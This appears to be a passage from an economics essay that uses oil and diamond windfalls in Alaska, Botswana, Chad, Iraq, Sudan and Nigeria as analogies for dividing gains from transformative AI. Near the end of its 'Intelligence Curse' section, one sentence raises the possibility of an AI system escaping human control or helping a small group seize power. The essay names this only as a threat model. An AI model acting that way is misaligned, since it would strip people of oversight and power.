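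Alaska Natives had never given up their rights to the land, and their unresolved claim was blocking a pipeline. In 1971 Congress gave them about 44 million acres and $962.5 million and extinguished their claims to the rest of the state, including the oil field. Waiting probably helped them, because the discovery of oil made oil companies and the state government impatient for a settlement. A weaker party can gain from deferral if the stronger one needs its consent before anyone can make money.

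Alaska had no rule for saving its early oil money and spent it quickly. *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026), an admiring history of the Alaskan system, reports that a single lease sale in 1969 raised $900 million, more than the whole state budget. Within a few years Alaska had the highest government spending per person of any state and little of lasting value to show for it.

In 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the pipeline, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution at the urging of Governor Jay Hammond. The amendment required at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar mineral income to go into a Permanent Fund, and it allowed the government to spend only the fund's earnings. It did not say who should get those earnings. Legislators first chose a dividend that grew with each year a person had lived in Alaska since 1959, knowing which voters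 this favoured. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982, and Alaska has paid equal dividends to residents since then.

Kaznacheev reports that the dividend has kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line since 1990, and repeats the local saying that it is the "third rail" of state politics, fatal to any politician who touches it. Events since 2016 make that saying doubtful. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, cutting it from a little over $2,000 to $1,022. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the payment each year like any other spending. A 2018 law allowed the state to draw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and legislators decide how to split the draw between dividends and public services.

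The 2025 dividend was about $1,000, the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation. Late that year, some lawmakers were calling for constitutional changes. By March 2026 the war with Iran had raised oil prices, and forecasters expected the state treasury to receive an extra $1 billion over 2026 and 2027. This eased the pressure, but the dispute continued.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, and the whole fund, including earnings that legislators may spend, has grown from $734,000 in 1977 to over $80 billion. The dividend formula, however, was only an ordinary law, and legislators stopped following it once the budget was tight.

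### Botswana

Botswana became independent in 1966 as one of the poorest countries in the world. Its tribal groups held the mineral rights in their own territories until the Mines and Minerals Act of 1967 transferred them to the state. In the same year, De Beers found the Orapa diamond deposit on land belonging to the Ngwato. The president, Seretse Khama, was Ngwato and had been heir to the group's chieftaincy.

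A veil of uncertainty explains little of this transfer. A mining company had been exploring Ngwato land for copper and nickel since 1959, so the Ngwato had better reason than most to think they would gain from keeping their rights. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's *An African Success Story* (2003) credits the transfer with preventing a conflict between groups over the diamonds. The Ngwato may also have given up less than it seems, because they made up much of Khama's support and could expect strong influence in the government that would receive the money.

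Like Norway, Botswana improved its terms after the discovery. The state took a 15% stake in the diamond company in 1969 and raised it to 50% in 1975. Governments spent much of the revenue on roads, schools and clinics, and set up a savings fund, the Pula Fund, in the 1990s. For about three decades the economy was among the fastest-growing in the world.

The gains did not reach everyone. Botswana is still one of the most unequal countries with available data. The government moved San communities out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002, and in 2006 the High Court ruled that it had acted unlawfully in the 2002 removals. The arrangement has nonetheless survived without a secession or a war over diamonds, and the governing party handed over power peacefully when it lost office in 2024 after 58 years.

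### Early claims and late spending

| | Public claim | Terms for companies | Saving and spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1963, six years before Ekofisk | Special tax in 1975 | Fund law in 1990, spending rule in 2001 |
| Alaska | 1959, nine years before Prudhoe Bay | Lease sale in 1969, later changes in tax | Savings amendment in 1976, dividends from 1982 |
| Botswana | 1967, the year of the Orapa discovery | 15% stake in 1969, half in 1975 | Public services from the 1970s, Pula Fund in the 1990s |

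All three places established the public's claim to the wealth before making most decisions about how to spend it, so they are poor examples of full deferral. The parties had already settled whether the wealth belonged to companies, to particular regions or to everyone, which would have been the hardest question to reopen. Leaving the spending open was then fairly safe in Norway and Botswana. It was costly in Alaska, where the state spent the first $900 million before anyone had made a rule to save it.

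An early claim of public ownership is not enough on its own. Simón Bolívar decreed in 1829 that mines belonged to the republic, and Venezuela inherited that principle long before its oil boom, yet Kaznacheev counts Venezuela among the failures. *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* describes a similar problem in fisheries. Coastal states won control of the fisheries near their shores, but groups inside those states then fought over the shares, and the article attributes much of the poor management that followed to these fights.

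With AI, companies and their investors already hold the claim that the public held in these cases. The nearest equivalent to Norway's 1963 law would be a public stake or a binding tax on very large profits, adopted before the profits arrive. Several proposals for AI funds are modeled on Alaska's. Governments would have less bargaining power than Norway had when it raised taxes on working oil fields. The Hoover Institution essay points out that the value of AI depends on continued innovation by private firms, which may invest less or move elsewhere if a government takes too much.

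### Whether good institutions explain the results

Perhaps Norway and Botswana did well because they were well governed, and their early rules were just one more sign of good government. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) provides the best-known evidence for this view. It compares growth between 1965 and 1990 in 87 countries, using an index that rates institutional quality from 0 to 1 on measures including corruption, the rule of law and the risk of expropriation. Among countries with poor institutions, those more dependent on natural resources grew more slowly. This difference was smaller where institutions were better, and it disappeared at a score of about 0.93, which 15 of the countries reached.

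The histories partly support this objection. Norway had an experienced civil service, and its laws from the early twentieth century already let companies use waterfalls for a fixed period before the installations passed to the state. Acemoglu and colleagues trace Botswana's success partly to older tribal assemblies in which people could criticise their chiefs. But the ratings that Mehlum and colleagues used date from the 1980s, well into the period of growth they are meant to explain, and resource money may already have improved or damaged the institutions. The study also did not compare countries that set rules early with countries that waited.

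Alaska is the most useful case here because its institutions changed much less than its rules. It had the same courts and elections when it spent its 1969 lease money as when it saved part of its royalties after 1976. Its good institutions did not lead it to save until voters wrote the requirement into the constitution. Good institutions also don't guarantee that a rule will last. According to the Hoover Institution, the US Social Security law of 1935 provided for a large reserve, but Congress had largely abandoned the plan within four years.

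Early rules and good institutions seem to depend on each other. Chad, for example, adopted a strict law on oil revenue before its exports began, but the government later dismantled the law. If so, an early rule for AI is most promising inside countries whose courts and voters can hold a winner to it. For an agreement between the United States and China, the closest precedent in these histories is the North Sea boundary. It lasted without a court to enforce it, but neither side ever had much reason to break it.

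## When promises to share later are kept or broken: Chad, Iraq and Sudan

A promise to hand over part of a windfall is harder to keep than the North Sea boundary was, because only one side has the money when the payment is due.

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argues that rulers and citizens can miss out on deals that would benefit both because nobody can enforce them. Under the Coase theorem, private parties with clear property rights and no bargaining costs will agree on whatever makes their combined gains largest, and use side payments to settle who gets what. The political equivalent would be for a ruler who was holding back the economy to sell power to the citizens, who would run the country better and pay the ruler a pension out of the extra income. But once the citizens held power, they would have no reason to keep paying. If the ruler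 instead stayed and promised to govern well in return for money, the ruler could take the money and govern as before. Courts can't hold a government to its promises as they would a company, because the government controls the courts and the police.

*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports this. Players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves, even if one side had more ways than the other.

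### How large a share B can count on

Suppose A will control a future total *W* and promises B a share *s* of it. If A breaks the promise, it keeps an extra *sW* but suffers a penalty *C*, which might be a fine, a strike or the loss of an ally. A has reason to keep the promise only if *C* is at least *sW*, so the largest share B can count on is *C* ÷ *W*. With a penalty of 20 and a total of 100, that share is 20%. If the total grows 100-fold and the penalty is still 20, the share falls to 0.2%. B gets at most 20 in both cases, and all the growth goes to A.

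Diminishing marginal utility does not rescue B. With logarithmic utility, A's gain from breaking the promise is

ln(*W*) − ln((1 − *s*)*W*) = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)),

and *W* has dropped out. Keeping back a promised 20% is worth 0.22 to A, and keeping back half is worth 0.69, however large the total. Unlike a party that fights over growth still to come, A risks only the penalty.

B's prospects therefore depend on whether the penalty grows with the total.

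| Penalty for breaking the promise | Largest credible share of 100 | Largest credible share of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum of 20 | 20% | 0.2% |
| A fifth of everything A holds | 20% | 20% |
| A fixed loss of wellbeing of 0.22 | 20% | 20% |

The first two rows hold for anyone who prefers more money to less. The third row assumes logarithmic utility and covers penalties such as prison or disgrace, which a billionaire may fear about as much as a millionaire does.

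If B can see that A will not share as promised, B may decide not to wait. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* models two sides that divide benefits each year. Neither can bind itself to a future division, and either can fight to lock in a share, though fighting destroys part of the benefits. The side that is growing stronger has to offer the side that is strong now enough to keep it from fighting. The most it can credibly offer is all of this year's benefits, plus what would remain of later years' benefits after it took the share it could then win by force.

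Suppose each year's benefits are worth 1 and next year's count for nine-tenths as much as this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. A war would destroy a fifth of it, leaving 8 to divide. A side with a 70% chance of winning now can therefore expect 5.6 from fighting. If its rival's chance of winning is about to rise from 30% to 50%, the rival can credibly offer up to 6.4, and they can avoid a war. If the rival's chance is about to rise to 80%, it can credibly offer at most 4.24. This is less than 5.6, so the declining side attacks despite the loss.

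Neither side in this example is misinformed about the other, so better information would not help. A government that expected a rival to pull far ahead through transformative AI would be in the declining side's position. Even a sincere promise of half the later gains might not reassure it.

### Chad

Chad adopted an early rule for dividing its oil revenue, with more enforcement mechanisms than almost any other oil state has had. In the late 1990s it was one of the world's poorest countries, with income per person of about a dollar a day. A group of oil companies led by Exxon wanted to develop three fields in the south, but the oil could reach the sea only through a pipeline of more than 1,000 kilometres, mostly across Cameroon. The companies and their banks would not go ahead without an international development agency as a partner. This gave the World Bank influence over the project, although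 the Bank and its private-sector arm contributed only about 9% of the planned cost.

The Bank used that position to press for rules on spending, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). A law of January 1999 reserved 10% of the state's royalties and dividends for a Future Generations Fund. Of the remainder, 80% of royalties and 85% of dividends had to go to priority sectors such as health, education, roads and rural development, and 5% of royalties to the oil-producing region. The companies would pay the money into an escrow account in London, which the government could draw on only under agreed conditions. A nine-member committee called the Collège, including four members from civil society, had to approve the spending.

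The first dispute came in August 2000, soon after the Bank approved the project. Chad spent much of a $25 million signing bonus on military equipment. The government replied, correctly, that the agreement did not cover the bonus and that it had arranged the purchase beforehand.

Oil revenue began to arrive in late 2003, sooner than planned, and rising prices made it much larger than expected. During 2005 the government asked the Bank to agree to changes in the law, but the Bank urged it to give the rules time. On December 29 Chad changed the law anyway. The government later said the national assembly had acted at the request of civil society groups that opposed the savings fund. The evaluators found this hard to reconcile with the timing and tone of the government's letters from 2005.

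The Government of Chad's amending law, *Loi n°002/PR/06* (2006), abolished the savings fund, which then held $36 million, and the government spent that money on its deficit. The law also cut the priority sectors' share to 65% of royalties and 70% of dividends. For royalties, this was a fall from 72%, because the old 80% applied only to what remained after saving. The change in definitions mattered more, because the new list of priority sectors included security and the cabinet could add others by decree. The share of royalties that the treasury could spend freely also rose from 13.5% to 30%. These changes let the government buy weapons while obeying the law.

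The Bank responded within about a week by suspending payments on all its projects in Chad and freezing the escrow account. This was the strongest penalty it had, and it brought Chad back to negotiations. In July 2006, the World Bank (2006) announced that Chad would devote 70% of its whole budget to priority programmes and create a fund to smooth its oil income. In return, the Bank accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund.

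The escrow account had already become much weaker. One person the evaluators interviewed said that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". At the government's request, the oil companies stopped paying into the account for a time, after obtaining a waiver from the Bank and another lender. According to unconfirmed reports, Chad had threatened to nationalise the companies' assets.

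In 2007 Chad spent about 58% of its budget on the priority sectors, mainly because military spending rose sharply. The World Bank asked for its money back, Chad repaid the $65.7 million on September 5, 2008, and the World Bank (2008) said that it could no longer support the project. Sudan Tribune's *World Bank cancels funding of Chadian oil pipeline* (2008) put Chad's expected oil revenue that year at about $1.4 billion, so the government needed only roughly seventeen days of oil income to repay the institution enforcing the agreement.

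This case is close to the first row of the table. Government revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, while the Bank's power to punish stayed the same or shrank. Its leverage was greatest before the companies built the pipeline, when it could still have stopped the project. The evaluators agree that revenue far above total foreign aid changed the balance, but they mostly blame the government's lack of commitment. They think no other design would have worked without that commitment. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government's commitment is most visible once breaking its word would do it little harm. Foreseeing the problem was not enough to solve it, since the Bank had listed fading commitment as a risk before any oil flowed.

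The government blamed its security problems for breaking the promise. The Darfur war had spilled over from Sudan, and rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and again in 2008. If President Idriss Déby believed that weapons would decide whether the regime survived, an extra dollar was worth far more to it than logarithmic utility suggests. This doesn't excuse breaking the promise, but it is a reason to have doubted it, because a ruler under attack will nearly always want to spend money set aside for others.

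The people waiting for clinics and schools had almost no power of their own. They couldn't freeze an account, and elections did not threaten Déby, who removed the constitutional limit on presidential terms in 2005 and won a third term in a vote the opposition boycotted. Access to clean water improved and more children enrolled in primary school, but infant and child mortality rose. The government put up buildings it could not operate because it had not budgeted for staff and supplies. Even so, the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group judged that the priority sectors probably received more than they would have without the Bank.

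The producing region's 5% of royalties survived the 2006 amendment, and the evaluators found that the region spent it comparatively well. The model predicts that a government will keep paying a small share like this, but one example cannot show that the share survived because it was small.

Chad later needed the savings it had given up. According to a later report by the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, oil revenue fell from 24.8% of GDP in 2011 to 4.1% in 2017 as prices and production dropped. OGEL's *Chad*, an index of the country's investment laws, lists a March 2023 law that nationalised the Esso companies' oil and pipeline assets. Legal ownership did not protect the companies, just as the 1999 law had not protected the poor.

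### Iraq

Iraq's 2005 constitution left much more undecided. Under Article 111, oil and gas belong to all Iraqis. Article 112 has the federal government manage "present fields" jointly with the oil-producing regions and provinces. It requires revenue to be distributed fairly in proportion to population, and leaves the details to a later law. It doesn't settle who manages fields developed afterwards. The drafters also postponed a decision on the status of Kirkuk, an oil-rich province that both Baghdad and the Kurds claim. They called for a referendum there by the end of 2007, but it never took place.

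Even the population rule was less definite than it sounds, because Iraq held no nationwide census between 1987 and 2024. In practice, the Kurdistan region received a negotiated 17% of federal spending, after deductions for national expenses.

The Iraqi cabinet approved a draft oil law in February 2007, but parliament did not pass it. The Kurds had their own parliament and army, and that August they passed an oil law for their region without waiting for a national one. They later signed contracts with foreign companies, including ExxonMobil in 2011. Around the start of 2014, they began sending oil to Turkey through their own pipeline, and Baghdad stopped its budget payments to the region. That June, when the Iraqi army fled from Islamic State fighters, Kurdish forces took over Kirkuk.

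The region now had a good outside option, meaning it could do well even if it walked away from the deal. In December 2014 the two governments agreed that the Kurds would hand over 550,000 barrels of oil a day, including oil from Kirkuk, in return for their 17%. The deal collapsed within months, with Baghdad complaining that it had received too little oil and the Kurds that they had received too little money.

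The Kurds' position weakened in 2017. They voted for independence in September, and in October federal troops retook Kirkuk, including oil fields that had supplied about half of Kurdish exports. The next federal budget cut the region's share to 12.67%. In 2022 Iraq's supreme court struck down the Kurdish oil law. In March 2023 an arbitration panel found that Turkey had broken a 1973 treaty by letting the Kurds export oil without Baghdad's consent, and Turkey closed the pipeline for two and a half years.

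By then Baghdad held most of the means of enforcement. It stopped funding the salaries of the region's public employees in May 2025, and exports resumed that September on terms much closer to what Baghdad wanted. The region agreed to deliver its crude to the state oil marketing company, and Baghdad agreed to resume paying salaries. The agreement initially ran only to the end of 2025. When the parties signed it, twenty years after the constitution, parliament had still not passed the oil law.

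The constitution's formula stayed the same between 2014 and 2018, but the region's share changed with control of Kirkuk and the export route. Powell describes this kind of bargaining, in which the thing in dispute is also a source of power. Keeping an independent pipeline would have strengthened the Kurds in every later negotiation, which helps explain why Baghdad resisted it even when both sides were losing income and teachers and nurses were going unpaid.

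### Sudan

Sudan's government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement, the main southern rebel group, ended two decades of civil war with a peace agreement in January 2005. It gave at least 2% of oil revenue to the oil-producing states and split the rest of the net revenue from southern wells equally between the national government in Khartoum and a new southern government. The south could keep its own army and would vote on independence in 2011. The parties set no terms for sharing or transporting the oil if the south left.

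Khartoum paid large sums during those six years, though the south suspected it of underpaying. Global Witness, a group that investigates corruption in natural resources, reported in 2009 that the main Chinese oil company's output figures were 9% to 26% higher than the government's. The south could put pressure on Khartoum by threatening the oil fields with its army or by pulling its ministers out of the national government, which it did for about two months in late 2007. A return to war would have put most of Sudan's oil income at risk, so Khartoum's penalty for breaking its promise grew with the windfall, unlike Chad's.

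The vote itself was a weaker deterrent than it might seem, because a threat to leave works only if the other side can prevent the departure by behaving well. Almost 99% of southern voters chose independence, and many of them would probably have done so even if Khartoum had published honest figures from the start.

South Sudan became independent on July 9, 2011, with about three-quarters of the former country's oil production, but the pipelines and the port were in Sudan. Sudan asked for about $36 a barrel to carry the oil, while South Sudan offered less than $1. Without an agreement, Sudan began to take oil in place of payment, and South Sudan accused it of stealing $815 million worth. In January 2012 South Sudan shut its wells, which had been producing about 350,000 barrels a day and supplying 98% of its government's revenue.

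In April South Sudanese troops occupied Heglig, Sudan's most important remaining oil field, for about ten days. The UN Security Council threatened both countries with sanctions. That September the two countries agreed on fees of roughly $9 to $11 a barrel, depending on the pipeline, plus $15 a barrel until Sudan had received about $3 billion. Production resumed in April 2013. By then about 150 million barrels, worth some $15 billion at $100 a barrel, had stayed in the ground. South Sudan could still pump that oil later, but it had gone more than a year with almost none of its normal revenue.

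Sudan and South Sudan could each stop the oil, and neither could earn much from the southern fields without the other. This is why they eventually reached a deal, and also why each believed it could hold out for better terms. It would have been easier to agree on a transport price, or at least name an arbitrator, in 2005, when the two sides did not yet know whether they would become separate countries.

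An equal split between two governments also does not guarantee that their citizens receive the money. In 2012 South Sudan's president, Salva Kiir, wrote to current and former officials that about $4 billion of public money was missing or stolen, and asked them to return it. Southern citizens lacked the power to make their own leaders account for the money, even though the south had enough power to make Khartoum pay.

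### What happens when the owners no longer need workers

The Kurds and the southern Sudanese could bargain because they controlled oil or territory that the other side needed. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is about people who lack such leverage. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening revolt. A government funded by taxes gains much more from building schools than one funded by oil, since educated workers earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have even weaker reasons to invest in people.

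The model shows why this could be serious. Suppose workers produce 60 of an economy's 100 units of output and can all refuse to work. Anyone who breaks a promise to them could lose up to 60, so they can insist on a large share. If AI raises total output to 10,000 while the workers still produce 60, a general strike reduces output by only 0.6%. If AI can also do their jobs, a strike doesn't reduce output at all. Today the penalty that workers can impose grows with the economy because they produce most of its output, but it could stop growing if transformative AI produces most of it instead.

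Drago and Laine compare two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, using work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and a small group around the president kept most of the wealth. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to build a welfare state. Two countries are too few to establish this, but they fit the model well because they had similar windfalls and their rulers faced different penalties for keeping the money.

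Drago and Laine do not expect the threat of revolt to protect people from an AI-rich autocracy. Rulers who make concessions under threat can withdraw them when the threat passes, and AI could help a state detect opponents early and fight them with cheap autonomous drones. They also note that even a neglectful oil state has some reason to educate its people for other work, because oil runs out, while the owners of AI have no such reason.

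One objection is that in a very rich world, supporting everyone would cost almost nothing. *The Intelligence Curse* replies that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point, and notes that geopolitical tension has risen despite record wealth. The objection is stronger than this reply allows. Under logarithmic utility, giving away 1% of a total lowers its owner's utility by only about 0.01, so a slight sense of duty or concern for reputation could be enough to motivate the gift. If the total had grown 1000-fold, that 1% would be ten times the original economy. People could then live very well on goodwill, as long as they never needed to demand anything. Drago and Laine argue more convincingly that nobody should feel secure about the long run under an arrangement that gives them no power.

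The comparison with oil may also fail because oil earns its owners a rent only while supply is limited. Companies can copy software cheaply, so if many of them offered similar AI, competition would push prices down towards cost and much of the gain would go to customers, though low prices would not help people with no income. Drago and Laine assume that a few companies and states will control advanced AI because building it takes so much capital. Even if they are wrong about the AI companies, the rents could go to whoever owns the chips, energy and land that every AI system needs.

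Economic incentives may also work too slowly to be the main danger. An AI system that could do every job could also help a small group seize power, or escape human control, and either could happen long before governments stopped funding schools. Those dangers might come first, but the argument about incentives would still matter, because people with little economic power would have fewer ways to resist a coup. Drago and Laine expect AI to spread gradually among several powerful actors, which gives incentives more time to work. A single company or country with an overwhelming lead could ignore competition, but they think it would be reckless to rely on its good intentions. They are more sympathetic to the hope that AI will help people coordinate and escape such pressures, but they expect AI to replace workers first.

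Their remedy is to change what people can do for themselves. They want developers to favour AI that makes individual workers more useful over AI that replaces them, and to spread control of it widely. They take a precedent from ancient warfare, drawing on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with it dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became more equal. It is not clear that AI developers could steer the technology this way, since a company will usually earn more from selling a complete replacement for a worker than from selling a tool that helps the worker.

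Elections are the best answer to the Intelligence Curse, because a vote keeps its value when its owner loses a job. Elections also penalize broken promises. If breaking a promise makes a government 20 percentage points more likely to lose office, its expected loss is a fifth of everything it controls, so the penalty grows with the total. Drago and Laine partly agree, citing Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with fairly strong democracies, such as Norway, escaped the damage. They doubt that many countries can copy Norway, and they say democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse but not sufficient. Voters can punish a government that fails to tax AI profits, but they cannot vote out the shareholders who own those profits, and a government that fears falling behind other countries may hesitate to tax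 them heavily.

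## What competition for oil money does to the total: Nigeria and the statistical evidence

The case for deferral assumes that the total will grow while the parties put off deciding how to divide it. But groups that expect to fight over a pool of money may take from it early so that their rivals can't, and then the total grows more slowly or shrinks.

The voracity effect is an extreme form of this, in which rival groups respond to a windfall by grabbing more than the windfall added. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) derives it from a model of a country with weak courts and a few powerful groups, such as provincial governments, strong unions or patronage networks that live on kickbacks. Each group can extract money from the treasury, which taxes every business in the formal economy, so a group that demands more gets much of the extra money from its rivals. Groups can protect their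 capital only by moving it where the treasury can't tax it, such as to a secret overseas account or the informal economy, but it earns less there.

Lane and Tornell's *Voracity and Growth* (1997), an earlier working paper, explains the mechanism with two groups. Suppose capital earns 10% a year in the formal economy and 6% in hiding. Each group raises its demands until the other would do just as well to hide its capital. Each therefore takes 4% of the formal capital a year, which leaves the other with a return of 6%. Together they take 8%, so the formal capital grows by 2%.

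If export prices rise and lift the formal return to 12%, each group can take 6% before the other would rather hide its capital. Together they take 12%, so the formal capital stops growing. The amount taken has risen by 4 percentage points, while the return has risen by only 2.

With *n* groups, a formal return of *a* and a hidden return of *b*, each group takes (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*n* − 1), so the damage falls as the number of groups rises.

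| Number of groups | Taken each year, before and after the windfall | Growth of formal capital, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8%, then 12% | 2%, then 0% |
| 5 | 5%, then 7.5% | 5%, then 4.5% |
| 11 | 4.4%, then 6.6% | 5.6%, then 5.4% |

Two strong factions do more harm than eleven weak ones. A single group does none, since it would only be taking from itself.

### When the effect disappears

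The effect also disappears if the groups can coordinate, or if laws stop them from drawing on the treasury at will. Tornell and Lane's *Are Windfalls a Curse?* makes a similar point about temporary booms. A government with undivided control of the budget will save part of the extra income, but when several claimants share control, their competition discourages saving.

Deferring the decision on how to divide a treasury lets the groups that press hardest take the most from it. A cap on each group's share would prevent this if someone could enforce it. The model fits competition within a country better than competition between the United States and China, which have no common treasury.

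Lane and Tornell also assume that groups respond only to the current amount of capital, not to who took too much in the past. They defend this by arguing that countries with voracious spending lack arrangements, such as the committee system of the US Congress, through which powerful groups can strike bargains and back them with threats. But they acknowledge that if groups are patient and can punish one another, almost any outcome is possible, including cooperation.

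Strulik's *The voracity effect revisited* (2012) finds a more basic problem. Whenever hiding capital is possible in the model, there is another stable outcome in which nobody hides any and every group is better off. It exists as long as people are fairly unwilling to shift consumption between years, which Strulik considers a mild condition. If the groups settle on that outcome, a windfall no longer reduces growth. Strulik's earlier *Poverty, Voracity, and Growth* (2011) takes into account that poor people must first meet basic needs, and finds voracious behaviour only in declining economies close to stagnation, which is far from what an economy would be like during an AI boom.

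In theory, leaving the division unsettled can shrink the total, but only in special circumstances. Nigeria is closer to those circumstances than most countries because it has powerful regional groups, weak courts and a treasury that has depended on oil since the 1970s.

### Nigeria's share for the producing areas

Nigeria's federal government returns part of its oil revenue to the areas that produce the oil. Nigerians call this derivation, and they have argued about the percentage since before independence.

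| Period | Share returned | What the share applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 50% | Mining rents and royalties, including offshore |
| 1970–1975 | 45% | Rents and royalties, onshore only from 1971 |
| 1975–1979 | 20% | Onshore rents and royalties |
| Around 1980 | 0% | |
| 1982–1992 | 1.5% | Oil revenue, paid into a development fund |
| 1992–1999 | 3% | Oil revenue, spent by a federal commission |
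| Since 1999 | At least 13% | All revenue from natural resources in the federation's common account |

Nigeria adopted the 50% rule early, when oil mattered little. Oil exports had begun only in 1958, and the regions lived mainly on exports of cocoa in the west, groundnuts in the north and palm oil in the east. Each region therefore had reason to want a large share of the revenue from whatever it produced. Nigeria thus settled the division at the start, and its rulers discarded the rule after oil became valuable.

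The 50% share did not prevent conflict. In February 1966 Isaac Boro, an Ijaw from the Niger Delta, proclaimed a Niger Delta Republic and fought the police for twelve days. The share went to the government of the Eastern Region, where the much more numerous Igbo dominated politics, so people living beside the wells received little of it.

Nigeria also went through two military coups that year, in January and July, along with massacres of Igbo living in the north. In May 1967 the military government announced that it would divide Nigeria's four regions into twelve states, which would have separated the Igbo heartland from most of the east's oil. Three days later the Eastern Region declared independence as Biafra. The war lasted until January 1970 and killed between 500,000 and 3 million people, mostly through hunger and disease. Oil gave both sides more to fight over, and both governments demanded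 royalties from Shell-BP, the main producer. But the massacres had already convinced many Igbo that they were not safe in Nigeria, and a different percentage probably would not have reassured them.

After the war the military government controlled both the army and the oil. It cut the producing areas' share under the derivation rule to 45% and then to 20%, while oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. By about 1980 those areas received nothing under the rule. As in Chad, the government changed how the money was divided once the amount was large and nobody could punish it for doing so.

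The other regions competed for the money too. Nigeria has gone from four regions to 36 states, partly because each new state receives its own payment from the common account. The government divides much of that account equally among the states, so local politicians have good reason to campaign for a state of their own. Each new state needs its own governor, assembly and civil service.

The windfall did little for the country as a whole. Income per person, adjusted for prices, was about $1,100 in both 1970 and 2000. Governments spent billions of dollars on a steelworks at Ajaokuta that has never gone into normal production. Competition for oil money is only part of the explanation, because Nigeria also had an overvalued currency, heavy debts and a collapse in oil prices in the 1980s.

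The clearest losses came when a dispute stopped production. In the early 1990s the Ogoni, a small ethnic group in the Niger Delta, campaigned for a share of the oil revenue and for compensation for spills. Shell stopped producing on their land in 1993, and the oil there stayed in the ground for at least three decades. In 1995 Sani Abacha's military government hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, who led the campaign, and eight others.

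The 1999 constitution, which ended military rule, raised the share to at least 13%. The drop from the earlier 50% is smaller than it appears, because the old share applied only to royalties and rents, while the new one also covers taxes on oil profits and the government's own oil sales. The total had also grown so much that the producing states received far more money than the Eastern Region ever had. Their delegates to a 2005 national conference still asked for 25% immediately and 50% later, and walked out when the other delegates offered 17%.

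The worst of the Niger Delta insurgency came after this increase. From about 2006 the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta, an alliance of armed groups, blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, and Nigeria's oil output fell by roughly a quarter between 2005 and 2009. The share was lower in the 1980s, yet there was less violence, which suggests that a low share was not the main cause. Military rule probably made revolt too dangerous then, and some people may still have seen the boom as a sign that their own turn would come, a reaction known as the tunnel effect. After 1999 politicians armed local gangs to help them win elections, and rising prices made stolen oil worth more.

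Much of the 13% also did not reach the villages. The constitution allocates it to state governments, and James Ibori, a former governor of Delta State, pleaded guilty in London in 2012 to fraud and money laundering involving nearly £50 million. As in 1966, there was a settled division of the money between governments but not within the producing area.

In 2009 President Umaru Yar'Adua offered the fighters an amnesty. About 30,000 people eventually enrolled for training and a monthly payment of 65,000 naira, then worth a little over $400. Attacks fell sharply, and most of the lost production returned within two years. The government had paid the people who could halt oil production rather than those who had lost farmland or fishing grounds to spills. When a later government cut the amnesty budget in 2016, a new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, attacked pipelines, and output fell to its lowest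 level in more than two decades.

Nigeria passed a petroleum law in 2021, thirteen years after the first version reached parliament. Oil companies had held back investment in the meantime because they did not know what taxes they would pay. The law requires them to put 3% of their annual operating costs into trusts for the communities around their facilities, though community leaders had asked for 10%. It also deducts the cost of sabotage from a community's trust, which gives residents a reason to protect the pipelines but punishes everyone in a village for what a few armed men do.

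### Oil discoveries and armed conflict

A single country can't show how often oil leads to war. *Do Giant Oilfield Discoveries Fuel Internal Armed Conflicts?* (Lei and Michaels, 2011) compares 193 countries between 1946 and 2008, before and after the discovery of giant fields, which hold at least 500 million barrels of recoverable oil or the equivalent in gas. The paper uses discoveries because war can affect oil prices and production, whereas the year of a giant discovery is hard to predict.

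They start with a simple model. A government and an opposition of equal size each decide whether to raise an army. Oil brings in revenue *R* per person, fighters give up a wage *w*, and a number *μ* measures how well the country resists political violence. Whoever ends up in power must give the other side a share *θ* of the revenue, between zero and one half. They fight if

2*R*(1 − 2*θ*) ÷ *w* > *μ*.

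If the winner takes everything, war breaks out once revenue *R* exceeds half of *μw*. Under a 60:40 rule that threshold is five times higher, and under an equal split war never breaks out.

This reverses Drexler's result that a larger total discourages fighting, because in this model fighting doesn't damage the oil and each additional dollar is worth as much as the last. The bigger the windfall, the more equally the rule has to divide it to prevent fighting. The model also assumes that the winner obeys the rule, but Nigeria's government did not.

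The data cover 782 giant fields in 65 countries. Oil production typically rose by 35–50% within four to ten years of a discovery. The chance of an internal armed conflict with at least 25 deaths in a given year rose by 5–8 percentage points within four to eight years of a discovery, from a base of about 10%.

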